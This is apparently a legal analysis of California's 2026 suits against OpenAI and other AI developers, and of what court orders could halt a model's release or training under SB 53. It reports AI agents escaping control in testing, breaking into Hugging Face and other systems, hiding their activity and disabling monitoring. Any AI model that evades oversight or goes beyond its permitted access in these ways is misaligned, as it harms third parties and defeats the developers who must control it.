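The state's suit is narrower and legally stronger. It names only OpenAI's company and its foundation, and the complaint's title lists "abatement, injunction, civil penalties, and other equitable relief". *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists an injunction, an order to stop the harm, disgorgement (giving up profits made through wrongdoing) and fines of $2,500 per violation. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) adds monetary damages, probably by mistake, since the complaint's title does not mention damages and the UCL does not provide for them.

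No news account reports a request to halt training or take ChatGPT offline. The complaint praises AI's potential in medicine and science, and attributes the danger to OpenAI's failure to secure and monitor its testing. Bonta told reporters that companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Unlike the nonprofits, which want OpenAI to stop, the state wants it to be careful.

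The state does not have the nonprofits' standing problem and can sue directly over a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Its UCL claim is at least partly about deception. OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued even when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

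That allegation closely resembles a framework violation but may not be one. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, which is a separate document from its internal policies. A rule that OpenAI wrote for its engineers about isolating test environments might appear nowhere in its framework. Breaking the rule would then violate no statute, but it could still make OpenAI's public assurances false, which is what the state uses the allegation to show.

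The state's best fact is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI will find its own figure hard to dispute, though it can argue about what the figure means. Stanciuc reports some of the other incidents in the complaint. Agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, and caused trouble at a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. In one case they gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of outside organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

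Boone describes a more worrying disclosure from early October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If that is right, it undermines a common answer to a request for an injunction, that the company is now watching more closely.

The 80 incidents help the state less with its claim to penalties. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the maximum under the UCL's $2,500 limit would be about $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. To reach a sum large enough to matter to OpenAI, the state would have to count something more numerous, such as the customers OpenAI allegedly misled. Disgorgement would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI had not yet sold the model it was testing, so any profit from the tests would be hard to identify. The injunction could change OpenAI's behavior more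 than either monetary remedy.

### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The state alleges that the company answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive with the Attorney General's office.

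The state could have gone to court just to enforce the subpoena. By suing over the conduct itself, it gets access to discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, without first proving that the company stonewalled. The complaint also alleges that nobody can know the true extent of the violations or the future risk while OpenAI withholds information. A judge may sympathize with that argument, but the state will probably still need the detailed records of the 80 incidents to show how often agents reached other people's systems and who at OpenAI knew.

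### Why the state's caption does not cite SB 53

The caption of California's most prominent suit against an AI developer does not name SB 53, the state's AI safety law. SB 53 could still play some part, because a caption usually lists the laws a plaintiff sues under, and a complaint can cite a violation of another law much later to support those claims. But the Associated Press reports on the two November suits do not mention SB 53 either, and the act's narrow definitions may explain why the state would rely on other laws.

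The first possible claim is that OpenAI failed to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. Agents that ran a covert message board and tried to hide their activity arguably fit the one category that requires no injury, which covers models that deceive their developer. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The state had already taken the position that the episode fell below the reporting threshold, and OpenAI's lawyers would cite that position in its defense.

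A framework violation would be a better fit because it requires no injury. But a framework deals with catastrophic risk. The July attack was the kind of event SB 53's definition covers, an autonomous cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, but it fell far short of the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that agents capable of taking over Hugging Face might next take over a power grid, a risk Bonta has publicly warned about. It would still have to find a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke, and the advocacy group Not For Private Gain has found that the framework largely covers models deployed outside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal experimental models. The state would also have to prove that they were frontier models, which depends on computing records that OpenAI holds.

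The state gains almost nothing by using SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the UCL's fraudulent prong covers misleading statements about any risk and has no good-faith exemption.

The state may also have a tactical reason for not basing its complaint on SB 53. OpenAI could respond to such a complaint by arguing that the act's civil penalty is the only remedy, and that argument, though probably wrong, could take months to resolve. Claims under nuisance law and the UCL's fraudulent prong avoid this dispute. If discovery reveals a clear framework violation, the state can ask to amend its complaint to add an SB 53 claim.

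SB 53 is even less useful to the nonprofits. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalty, so they would face a dispute over whether private groups can borrow the act for their own claims at all. Winning that dispute would not get them what they want, because a court would most naturally order a company that had broken its framework to follow it, and each company's framework presumably allows it to build more capable models.

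SB 53's central duty could therefore go untested in both of the cases that come closest to testing it. A ruling for the state would show that a court can control how a developer tests its models, but not that a court can enforce a published safety promise by injunction.

### How the companies have answered

Boone reports that OpenAI has responded publicly to the state's suit by saying it seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a weak legal defense, because California nuisance law lets the state sue one contributor to a nuisance without suing the others. The response may also hurt OpenAI and its competitors in the nonprofits' case, because OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has come close to agreeing with the claim the nonprofits are trying to prove, that none of the five companies can control its models.

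Pusateri's other points help the company more. OpenAI maintains that most of the cases it has found were low in severity, with little or no impact. It has published technical and independent reports and created a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions. San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August the company announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. After Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

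OpenAI can argue that no injunction is necessary because it has already done what a judge might order. Courts consider that argument, but they are wary of it when a defendant reforms only after someone sues. The state can use the July dates as a good reply. If LASST's account is right, OpenAI discovered a compromised tool, took it offline, and started testing again two days later, and within the week its agents were inside Hugging Face. An order requiring OpenAI to satisfy someone else that its safeguards are adequate would protect the public better than a pause the company can end whenever it is satisfied with them itself.

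OpenAI has called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI welcomed the state's lawsuit because it recognized a danger that the group had "long raised alarms about".

CBS News reported a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. That suit makes it harder for the defendants to settle the nonprofits' case by jointly promising to slow down, because it challenges that kind of agreement among competitors. A judge's order would not depend on the companies agreeing with each other.

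### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling, a hearing date, a formal answer from any defendant, or an attempt to move to federal court in either November case. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, and about as long to seek a transfer to federal court, so the defendants' first filings may not arrive until the middle of December or later.

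There is also no report that either set of plaintiffs has asked for a preliminary injunction. Both complaints seek injunctions, but without a separate motion the judge would not normally consider one until the case ends. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day of the filing that Florida had made such a motion in its own courts. Waiting makes some sense for California while it lacks the records of the 80 incidents and OpenAI's training pause continues. The nonprofits will find a delay harder to explain. They allege that the companies are rapidly approaching a runaway process that humans cannot control, and every month they wait to request an emergency order gives the defendants a reason to question whether there is an emergency.

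## What could an order stop: training, internal use or release?

The four nonprofits want to freeze five companies at once. But under both the UCL and nuisance law, an injunction must fit the violation, so a judge who finds a violation normally starts with the smallest order that would end it.

As Ziosi et al. explain in their Carnegie report, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk practices, so an order against a company that breaks its framework has to fit the rule the company wrote. The company in our example released its April model without the promised filter on biological weapons requests. A judge can order it to keep the model off the market until the filter works. But the promise covers only release, so it gives the judge no reason to stop the company from training a successor or its engineers from using the April model unfiltered.

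### What the companies have promised to halt

SB 53 steers companies toward promises about release and internal use. The ten topics that a framework must cover, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" and the risk from internal use, but not the decision to start or continue training. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development", so a company may promise to halt a training run, but its framework can be complete without that promise.

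The act defines "deploy", its word for release, as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company under an order not to deploy could therefore keep using the model in its own research and sending it to outside testers. The act doesn't define what it means to use a model "extensively". Ten engineers trying out a model probably aren't using it extensively, while thousands of copies writing the company's code around the clock probably are. Cases in between are open to dispute unless the framework sets a threshold.

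Whether a court can enforce a promise depends as much on its wording as on its subject. "We will not deploy the model until the filter is running" is a firm commitment that a judge can enforce as written. "We will deploy only if our safety committee finds the risk acceptable" commits the company to a procedure but leaves the result up to the company. A judge could order the committee to meet, but would hesitate to overrule it. "We may pause training if risks increase" does not commit the company to pausing.

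Anthropic designated its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers with matching safeguards. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, published since 2023, remains voluntary.

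The voluntary policy has also become less strict. Its earlier version committed Anthropic to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that approach in the third version because the overall risk depends on several developers, and it separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. A promise to hold back that depends on competitors' conduct is hard to enforce because the state would have to prove facts about several companies to show that one had broken it.

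The Attorney General might still argue that the voluntary policy is legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy's introduction describes it in very similar terms, as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Anthropic would answer that the duty applies to the document a developer publishes to comply with the act, and that it has clearly identified that document. Anthropic's reading seems better, partly because the alternative would punish companies for publishing more than the law requires. But the act's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim in the voluntary policy could still violate the act.

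The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 had a clear halt clause. Models with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment. Models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. A judge could fairly easily have turned that clause into an order to stop a training run, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI left the commitment out of its SB 53 framework. The text may change again. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules because of the attack on Hugging Face.

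The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a "safety case", a detailed argument that the company has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. The company reviews one before an external launch if the model has reached a critical capability level, and before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly accelerate AI research. The second condition could support an order about internal use. But the company decides whether each safety case is good enough. The state could easily prove that Google never carried out a review, but it would struggle to prove that Google should have reached a different conclusion.

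A framework violation is therefore most likely to support an order about release. It could support an order about internal use if the company made a specific promise, and an order about training only if the company volunteered a condition under which it would stop training. OpenAI seems to see the same gap. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Even that change would not require companies to stop a training run.

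### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a framework violation concerned one clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards to stop models at that level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

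OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

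A lawsuit would largely depend on which of the two readings is right. On the Midas Project's reading, the state needs to prove only that OpenAI rated the model "high" and left out the safeguards. OpenAI has publicly announced the rating. On OpenAI's reading, the state must also prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI can't measure reliably.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state. OpenAI could answer that a safety framework isn't a contract, and that a company facing a penalty deserves fair warning of what the rule requires. The clarification in the safety report may show what OpenAI meant by the clause, but it can't replace the clause. Under SB 53, a company changes its framework by publishing the modified version with a justification. Nathan Calvin of Encode similarly complained that OpenAI had neither followed its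 plan nor updated it before the release.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed nine months later, was about agents that escaped during testing. If the state had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex and won, the order that best fit the violation would have required OpenAI to add the missing safeguards, and perhaps to suspend access until it had, but would not have prevented it from training its next model.

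### Whether a developer can amend its way out

The company could delete its promise about the filter when the judge is about to order it to keep the April model off the market. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly.

The company and the Attorney General could also dispute when a change to the framework takes effect. A company might change its framework on June 1, release the model on June 2 and publish the change on June 30. It would argue that the 30-day period makes sense only if an amendment can take effect before publication. The Attorney General would reply that the act requires a company to comply with the framework it *publishes*, so the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one. The text doesn't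 settle the point, but the Attorney General's reading fits the act's purpose better, because if a company could amend its framework in secret, nobody outside it could tell whether it was keeping its promises.

An amendment doesn't erase the April violation, so the claim for a penalty survives, but the request for an injunction is more vulnerable. If the amendment comes before the judge rules, the company will argue that the request is moot because there is nothing left to prevent. The UCL lets a judge enjoin a company that "has engaged" in an unlawful practice, but the judge would still want a reason to expect another violation. If the company has removed the promise for good, selling the model without the filter no longer violates the framework.

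If the company amends its framework after the order, the effect depends on how the judge worded the order. An order to "comply with your framework" probably changes whenever the framework does, so the company could free itself by editing the document. An order to "stop offering the model until the filter is running" doesn't depend on the framework, so the company would have to keep obeying it until it persuaded the judge to modify or dissolve it. California law lets a judge do that if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if justice requires it.

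The developer could cite a U.S. Supreme Court case about a bridge to argue that the order against it should lapse once the underlying promise is gone. In 1852, the Court ordered the owners of a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling to raise or remove it because it obstructed steamboats. Congress then passed a law declaring the bridge lawful, and the Court later refused to enforce its own order. The Attorney General would answer that Congress, not the bridge company, changed the rule in that case. A judge has good reason to be less accommodating to a defendant that rewrites its own obligation after losing in court.

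The judge probably couldn't forbid all amendments, because SB 53 expressly provides for them and requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. An order seems easier to defend if it only holds the company to the filter promise for the April model and requires notice to the Attorney General before any change that affects that model. The state could also check the company's justification for an amendment. SB 53 doesn't require a good justification, but it prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the company wrote that the filter had become unnecessary because the model couldn't help with biological weapons, the state could produce the March tests showing that it could.

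The act itself sets one condition on release that a company can't amend away. The company must publish a transparency report, which summarizes a new frontier model's risk assessments, before or when it releases the model. A judge could delay a launch until the company publishes that report, which might take only a few days. But if the company skipped an assessment, it would have to disclose the gap in the report or misstate it, and a misstatement would be another violation.

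### Models below the computing threshold

A developer may also escape an order because its model was trained with too little computation. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many took "considerably less". Counting later training, as the act requires, doesn't change this, since Anthropic's figures already include it.

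The rule could still bring an upgraded version of a model under the act. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on an original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Six months later it trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The upgraded model is a frontier model, although the additional training used less than a fifth of the total.

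A company could avoid that result by training a new model from scratch with more efficient methods. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The act counts the computing power used to train the model in question, and it has no express rule for adding the computing power used to train the larger "teacher" model. The company would argue that the teacher's training does not count toward the small model's total.

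An order would therefore depend on which model the dispute concerned. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Kaplan's statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. The idea that they exceed it is an outsider's guess, and the state would need Anthropic's records to confirm it.

For models that do fall below the threshold, other parts of the act support the company's argument that breaking a promise about them isn't a framework violation. The whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to *foundation* models, a much broader category with no computing threshold, so the Legislature evidently knew how to cover smaller models. Developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models. In the opening findings, the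 Legislature anticipates that models behind the frontier may one day need "additional legislation". Oddly, the act may therefore protect an employee who reports a danger from a smaller model even though the Attorney General can't enforce the framework against that model.

A company might similarly argue that an unfinished model isn't yet a frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished run may not have reached that figure. But the act also applies to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes little sense unless a model can count as a frontier model from the start of its run. The Attorney General probably has the better argument, but the dispute matters only if the framework contains a promise about training.

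If the model is outside the act, the state has to rely instead on claims such as fraud or public nuisance, which have no computing threshold.

### Six possible orders, from narrow to broad

The table starts with orders that leave the company's business largely intact and ends with one that nobody can reverse.

| Order | Violation that could justify it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | The company sells a model without a filter it promised | The filter works |
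| Delay a release | The company plans to launch without a promised test or a transparency report | The company completes the test or publishes the report |
| Withdraw a model | The company has released a dangerous model and can't add the promised safeguard while the model stays available | The safeguard works |
| Halt a training run | The company breaks a promise to stop, or its agents keep escaping during training | The company meets its own condition or shows that it can contain the agents |
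| Appoint a monitor | The company repeatedly breaks its framework or lies about following it | A set period passes without violations |
| Delete the weights | The company can't secure a dangerous model, or built it by unlawful means | Nothing |

Delaying a release is probably the easiest order to justify, because no customers are using the model yet and the framework may name the exact condition the company has failed to meet. Withdrawing a released model is harder to justify because people already depend on it. A judge might prefer a partial withdrawal, such as blocking biology questions or limiting access to vetted customers, if that would remove the danger.

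The judge may not know in advance whether the company can withdraw a model cleanly. Amendments described by the California Assembly in 2025 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. The enacted law has no such requirement, so the state might have to use evidence in the lawsuit to establish whether the company can do this.

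An order to halt training would be hard to get for two reasons. First, it needs a violation that would justify halting training, and a framework probably won't provide one. A nuisance claim like the one over the agents that disabled hospital records is more promising. Second, even on that claim, the judge would probably stop only the hacking tests, and the company could keep training the model in other ways. The case for stopping the whole run would be stronger if ordinary training also gave agents internet access and they had repeatedly broken into other people's systems.

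It is also difficult to describe what the company must not do. A court can punish disobedience only if the order is clear. An order such as "do not train a more capable model", the kind of freeze the nonprofits want, invites a dispute about what "more capable" means. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models' behavior.

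A limit based on pretraining loss would be convenient for a judge because loss is a number. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that using loss this way has drawbacks. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, could make a model far more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss. A judge would do better to halt a particular training run or kind of test and state the condition for resuming it.

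A monitor is someone outside the company who checks whether it is obeying the court. Appointing one burdens the company less than stopping a product, but the monitor may see every model the company builds for years. A single missed test wouldn't normally justify that, but a history of broken promises might, particularly if the company had also misled the public about them. California has recently made suitable people easier to find. The Governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A judge could choose a monitor from these organizations or from the registry.

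Deleting weights is the most extreme order because it destroys the model itself. The nearest precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. Everalbum agreed to the order in a settlement, so no judge had to decide whether deletion went too far. Deletion also suited Everalbum's unusual violation, which was using the photos improperly to build the models. The company that skipped a filter, by contrast, built its model lawfully and broke its promise only when it released the model. An order to store the weights offline would protect the public almost as well and preserve evidence for the trial.

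California may eventually have a more direct way to stop a model. In November 2026, the Governor's office published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. They would also require independent safety testing during training and before release. Under such a law, the state could act without showing that a company had broken a commitment in its own document. Officials may want a faster power without conceding that courts lack a slower one, so the proposal is weak evidence that the state has no shutdown power today. A developer could still cite it for that point until the Legislature acts.

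### Computers in other states and copies already released

Many of the computers that train frontier models are outside California. Their location doesn't prevent a California judge from stopping a training run, because an injunction binds people and companies. If the judge orders a company based in San Francisco to stop a training run in Texas, its managers in San Francisco have to give the instruction, and the court can hold the company in contempt if they don't.

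The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle across a national border in *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952). Sidney Steele, who lived in San Antonio, assembled watches in Mexico City and stamped them "Bulova" without permission. The Court held that a federal court in Texas could forbid him from doing this in Mexico because that court had power over him.

The court needs personal jurisdiction over the defendant. It clearly has this over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are all headquartered in California. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas, so the state would have to show that its claim arises from or relates to what SpaceX does in California, such as selling its AI models to customers there. That would be easier to show for a claim about release than for one about a training run in another state.

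A judge with power over the company must still decide whether California's statutes apply to the conduct. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), employees who lived in other states used the UCL to claim unpaid overtime for work they had done outside California. They pointed out that Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to classify them as exempt from overtime. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that the UCL does not normally govern conduct outside the state, and that the unlawful act was failing to pay the overtime, not deciding to classify the workers as exempt.

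A developer could argue by analogy that deciding in San Francisco to skip a safeguard isn't unlawful until computers in Texas carry out the unsafe run. The Attorney General could persuasively reply that engineers in San Francisco may start, adjust and monitor the run, which would put much of the conduct in California wherever the chips are. The question of location hardly arises for a release, because the company offers the model to Californians. The constitutional limits on California's power over business in other states are a separate matter.

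The effect of an order depends more on whether the company still controls the model than on where the computers are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. If it has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and each copy works without the company's help. A judge could order the company to take down its download page and to ask other websites to remove theirs. But an injunction binds only the defendant and those who act with it or on its behalf, so it doesn't bind a student in Ohio or a laboratory in Singapore that has already downloaded the model. The court also has no practical way to find every copy.

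SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, because its definition of the term includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying". A broken promise about such a release could therefore justify the same order as one about a model kept on the company's own servers. But once the company has published the weights, an order can do little more than stop it from publishing the next version.

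## What would a judge have to find to stop a developer before trial?

A trial may come too late to block a release or interrupt a training run, so the Attorney General would need a preliminary injunction. In deciding whether to grant one, California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial. They also compare the harm the plaintiff (or the public, if the state is suing) would probably suffer before trial without the order to the harm the defendant would suffer under it. A strong showing on one of these factors makes up for a weaker showing on the other, but a judge can't grant the order, however grave the danger, if the plaintiff has no real chance of winning.

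Suppose the state sues the company that released its April model without the promised filter on biological weapons requests. If the promise is plain and the company's logs show that the filter was off, the state will probably win at trial, so moderate evidence of danger may be enough for an injunction before then. If the case depends on whether a vaguely worded promise covered the model, the judge will want much better evidence that someone could be hurt before trial. Either way, the judge can reach the opposite conclusion after hearing all the evidence.

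### When a court presumes that the public would suffer more

A government plaintiff can sometimes start with an advantage on the second factor. The California Supreme Court's *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) concerned a hazardous waste site. The trial judge read the company's county permit as covering mainly geothermal waste and pesticide containers, but over two months about 66 percent of the waste came from other industries. The county's zoning law expressly allowed injunctions against violations, and the judge ordered the company to stop taking the unauthorized waste. The company appealed, arguing that the judge should have balanced the hardships first.

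The court upheld the order and set out a rule for such cases:

1. The government must show a reasonable probability that it will win under a law that specifically provides for injunctions.
2. The judge then presumes that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would suffer under it.
3. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harms and considers how strong the government's case is.

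The court reasoned that when a legislature bans an activity and authorizes injunctions against it, it has already decided that the activity significantly harms the public. At the third step, neither the strength of the government's case nor the balance of harms automatically prevails. A judge can grant the order because the government's case is clear, even if the defendant would suffer more, or refuse it because the defendant's losses would be far greater.

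The waste company did not overcome the presumption. It stood to lose substantial revenue, but it could still process the waste its permit allowed. A developer ordered to withhold one model could still sell its others, so it would have similar trouble showing grave harm from lost sales alone.

A state can also rely on *IT Corp.* when the framework it is enforcing is badly worded. The permit in that case was ambiguous, so the trial judge held hearings on nine days, studied the permit application and heard the county's planning director explain what both sides had discussed. The California Supreme Court accepted the judge's reading as reasonable. It also rejected a stricter "clear showing" standard, because that would have required almost as much proof as a trial. So OpenAI's concession that its framework was "ambiguous" about GPT-5.3-Codex would not have been enough to defeat a request for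 a preliminary injunction.

### Whether the presumption covers a broken framework

Whether the presumption applies depends on which law the judge looks at, because the UCL provides for injunctions but SB 53 doesn't provide for one against a framework violation.

The Attorney General would rely on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because section 17203 plainly authorizes injunctions and a UCL suit enforces the UCL itself, as the court explained in the Bank of America case. The state could add that SB 53 makes framework violations unlawful, so the Legislature has already decided that they are against the public interest.

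The company would answer that the presumption rests on a legislature's judgment about a particular harm. Imperial County had considered misuse of land and chosen injunctions as a remedy. The UCL covers almost every unlawful business practice in California, including false labels on locks, so its injunction clause is weak evidence of how much harm a developer does by violating its AI framework. The Legislature chose a civil penalty when it considered those frameworks specifically.

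*People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2020), the best-known recent case, doesn't settle the question. The state sued under both the UCL and an employment law with its own injunction clause, and the California Court of Appeal based the presumption on the employment law. Uber and Lyft cited an earlier decision that upheld a UCL injunction against a law firm without mentioning the presumption, but the court gave that omission no weight because a decision isn't authority for a point it doesn't consider.

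The Attorney General's argument fits the wording of *IT Corp.*, but the company's fits the reasoning better. A trial judge could adopt either, so the state should bring enough evidence of actual harm to win without the presumption. The question matters less for a public nuisance claim, because the state must show substantial harm to the public anyway to establish that it will probably prove a nuisance.

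If the developer broke a disclosure duty, the state might have another way to prove harm. CEQA Developments describes a ruling under California's environmental review law that the public's loss of legally required information can alone justify a preliminary injunction. But the court refused to presume that this loss is usually enough. If judges treated SB 53 the same way, they could delay a launch over a missing transparency report without finding the model dangerous, as long as the state explained why the missing information mattered.

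### How California won an injunction against Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft classified their drivers as independent contractors, so the drivers did not get employees' minimum wage, overtime pay or sick leave. In 2018, the California Supreme Court adopted a test that treats workers as employees unless the company proves three things, including that the work is outside the usual course of its business. Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), in force from January 2020, wrote the test into statute and authorized the Attorney General and some city attorneys to seek injunctions against misclassification. The Attorney General and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco filed a complaint against the two companies (FordHarrison, *San Francisco Superior Court Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction*, 2020).

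| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 5, 2020 | The state and the three cities sue |
| June 25 | They ask for a preliminary injunction |
| August 10 | Judge Ethan Schulman grants it |
| August 20 | The Court of Appeal suspends the order during the appeal |
| October 22 | The Court of Appeal upholds the order |
| November 3 | Voters approve Proposition 22, which exempts app-based drivers from AB 5 |
| November 20 | The Court of Appeal denies a rehearing but lets the companies ask the trial court to lift the order |
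| February 10, 2021 | The California Supreme Court declines to review the case |

The companies first asked Schulman to pause the case, perhaps until the vote on Proposition 22. He refused, writing in his *Order on People's Motion* that they were not entitled to "an indefinite postponement of their day of reckoning."

On the merits, Uber and Lyft submitted evidence from business professors that the companies ran technology platforms and that drivers were their customers. Judge Schulman found an "overwhelming likelihood" that the state would win, because riders pay Uber and Lyft for rides, which makes it hard to describe driving as outside the companies' business.

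The companies offered extensive evidence of harm. Each had more than 300,000 drivers in California, and both said they would have to hire managers and payroll staff, schedule shifts, cut the number of drivers and raise prices, none of which they could do "on the flick of a switch." The Court of Appeal replied that they had known since the 2018 decision that their model would probably have to change. It also thought their emphasis on their size worked against them, because it showed how many workers were going without benefits.

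The state relied on declarations (sworn written statements) from 10 drivers, while 32 drivers gave them for the companies. The state's evidence was enough because nobody disputed that the companies withheld the benefits. The appeal judges were willing to assume that a mistaken injunction would do the companies grave or irreparable harm. They still upheld the order because the state's case was so strong and the Legislature had specifically authorized injunctions.

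The companies also argued that the order was mandatory, since it would force them to rebuild their businesses, and that a judge should grant a mandatory order before trial only in an extreme case. The court was unsure whether the order was mandatory but didn't need to decide, because a judge could consider the burden of compliance when balancing the harms.

Uber and Lyft may also have made a tactical mistake. Before the hearing, Schulman asked both sides how he could word an injunction to limit the harm to the businesses and their drivers. The companies suggested no wording and argued only that he should refuse the order. On appeal, the judges had little sympathy for the companies' complaint that the order was too broad.

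Uber and Lyft avoided the order when voters passed Proposition 22. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court won't disturb preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft* (2021) notes that the companies heavily financed the measure. The order was on hold during the appeal, so they never had to reclassify their drivers under it.

### What an AI developer could take from the Uber case

A judge would probably give little weight to the cost to a developer of keeping its own promise. Uber and Lyft had to adapt to a rule that judges and legislators had written, whereas the company that promised a filter chose the filter itself and could have scheduled the launch for when it was ready. It would also be risky for the company to argue, as Uber and Lyft did, that the judge should issue no order at all. If it offered to block biology questions while it finished the filter, the judge would have an alternative to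 ordering the model withdrawn.

But the state would have a harder case against the developer. AB 5 had its own injunction clause and made the companies prove that their drivers were contractors, while under SB 53 the state has to prove the violation. The harm would also be harder to show. Ten drivers could describe the overtime pay and sick leave they had already missed, but the state would have no declarations from victims if the feared harm came from a biological weapon that didn't exist yet.

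The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI is somewhere in between, because it has an identifiable victim. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. That harm is real but modest, and the state would have to persuade a judge that another escape could do much more damage.

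### Whether the court should leave the problem to someone else

Even if the state proves a violation, the developer can argue for equitable abstention, in which the judge declines to use the court's power because the dispute belongs with legislators or regulators. This may be the developer's best argument against a broad order.

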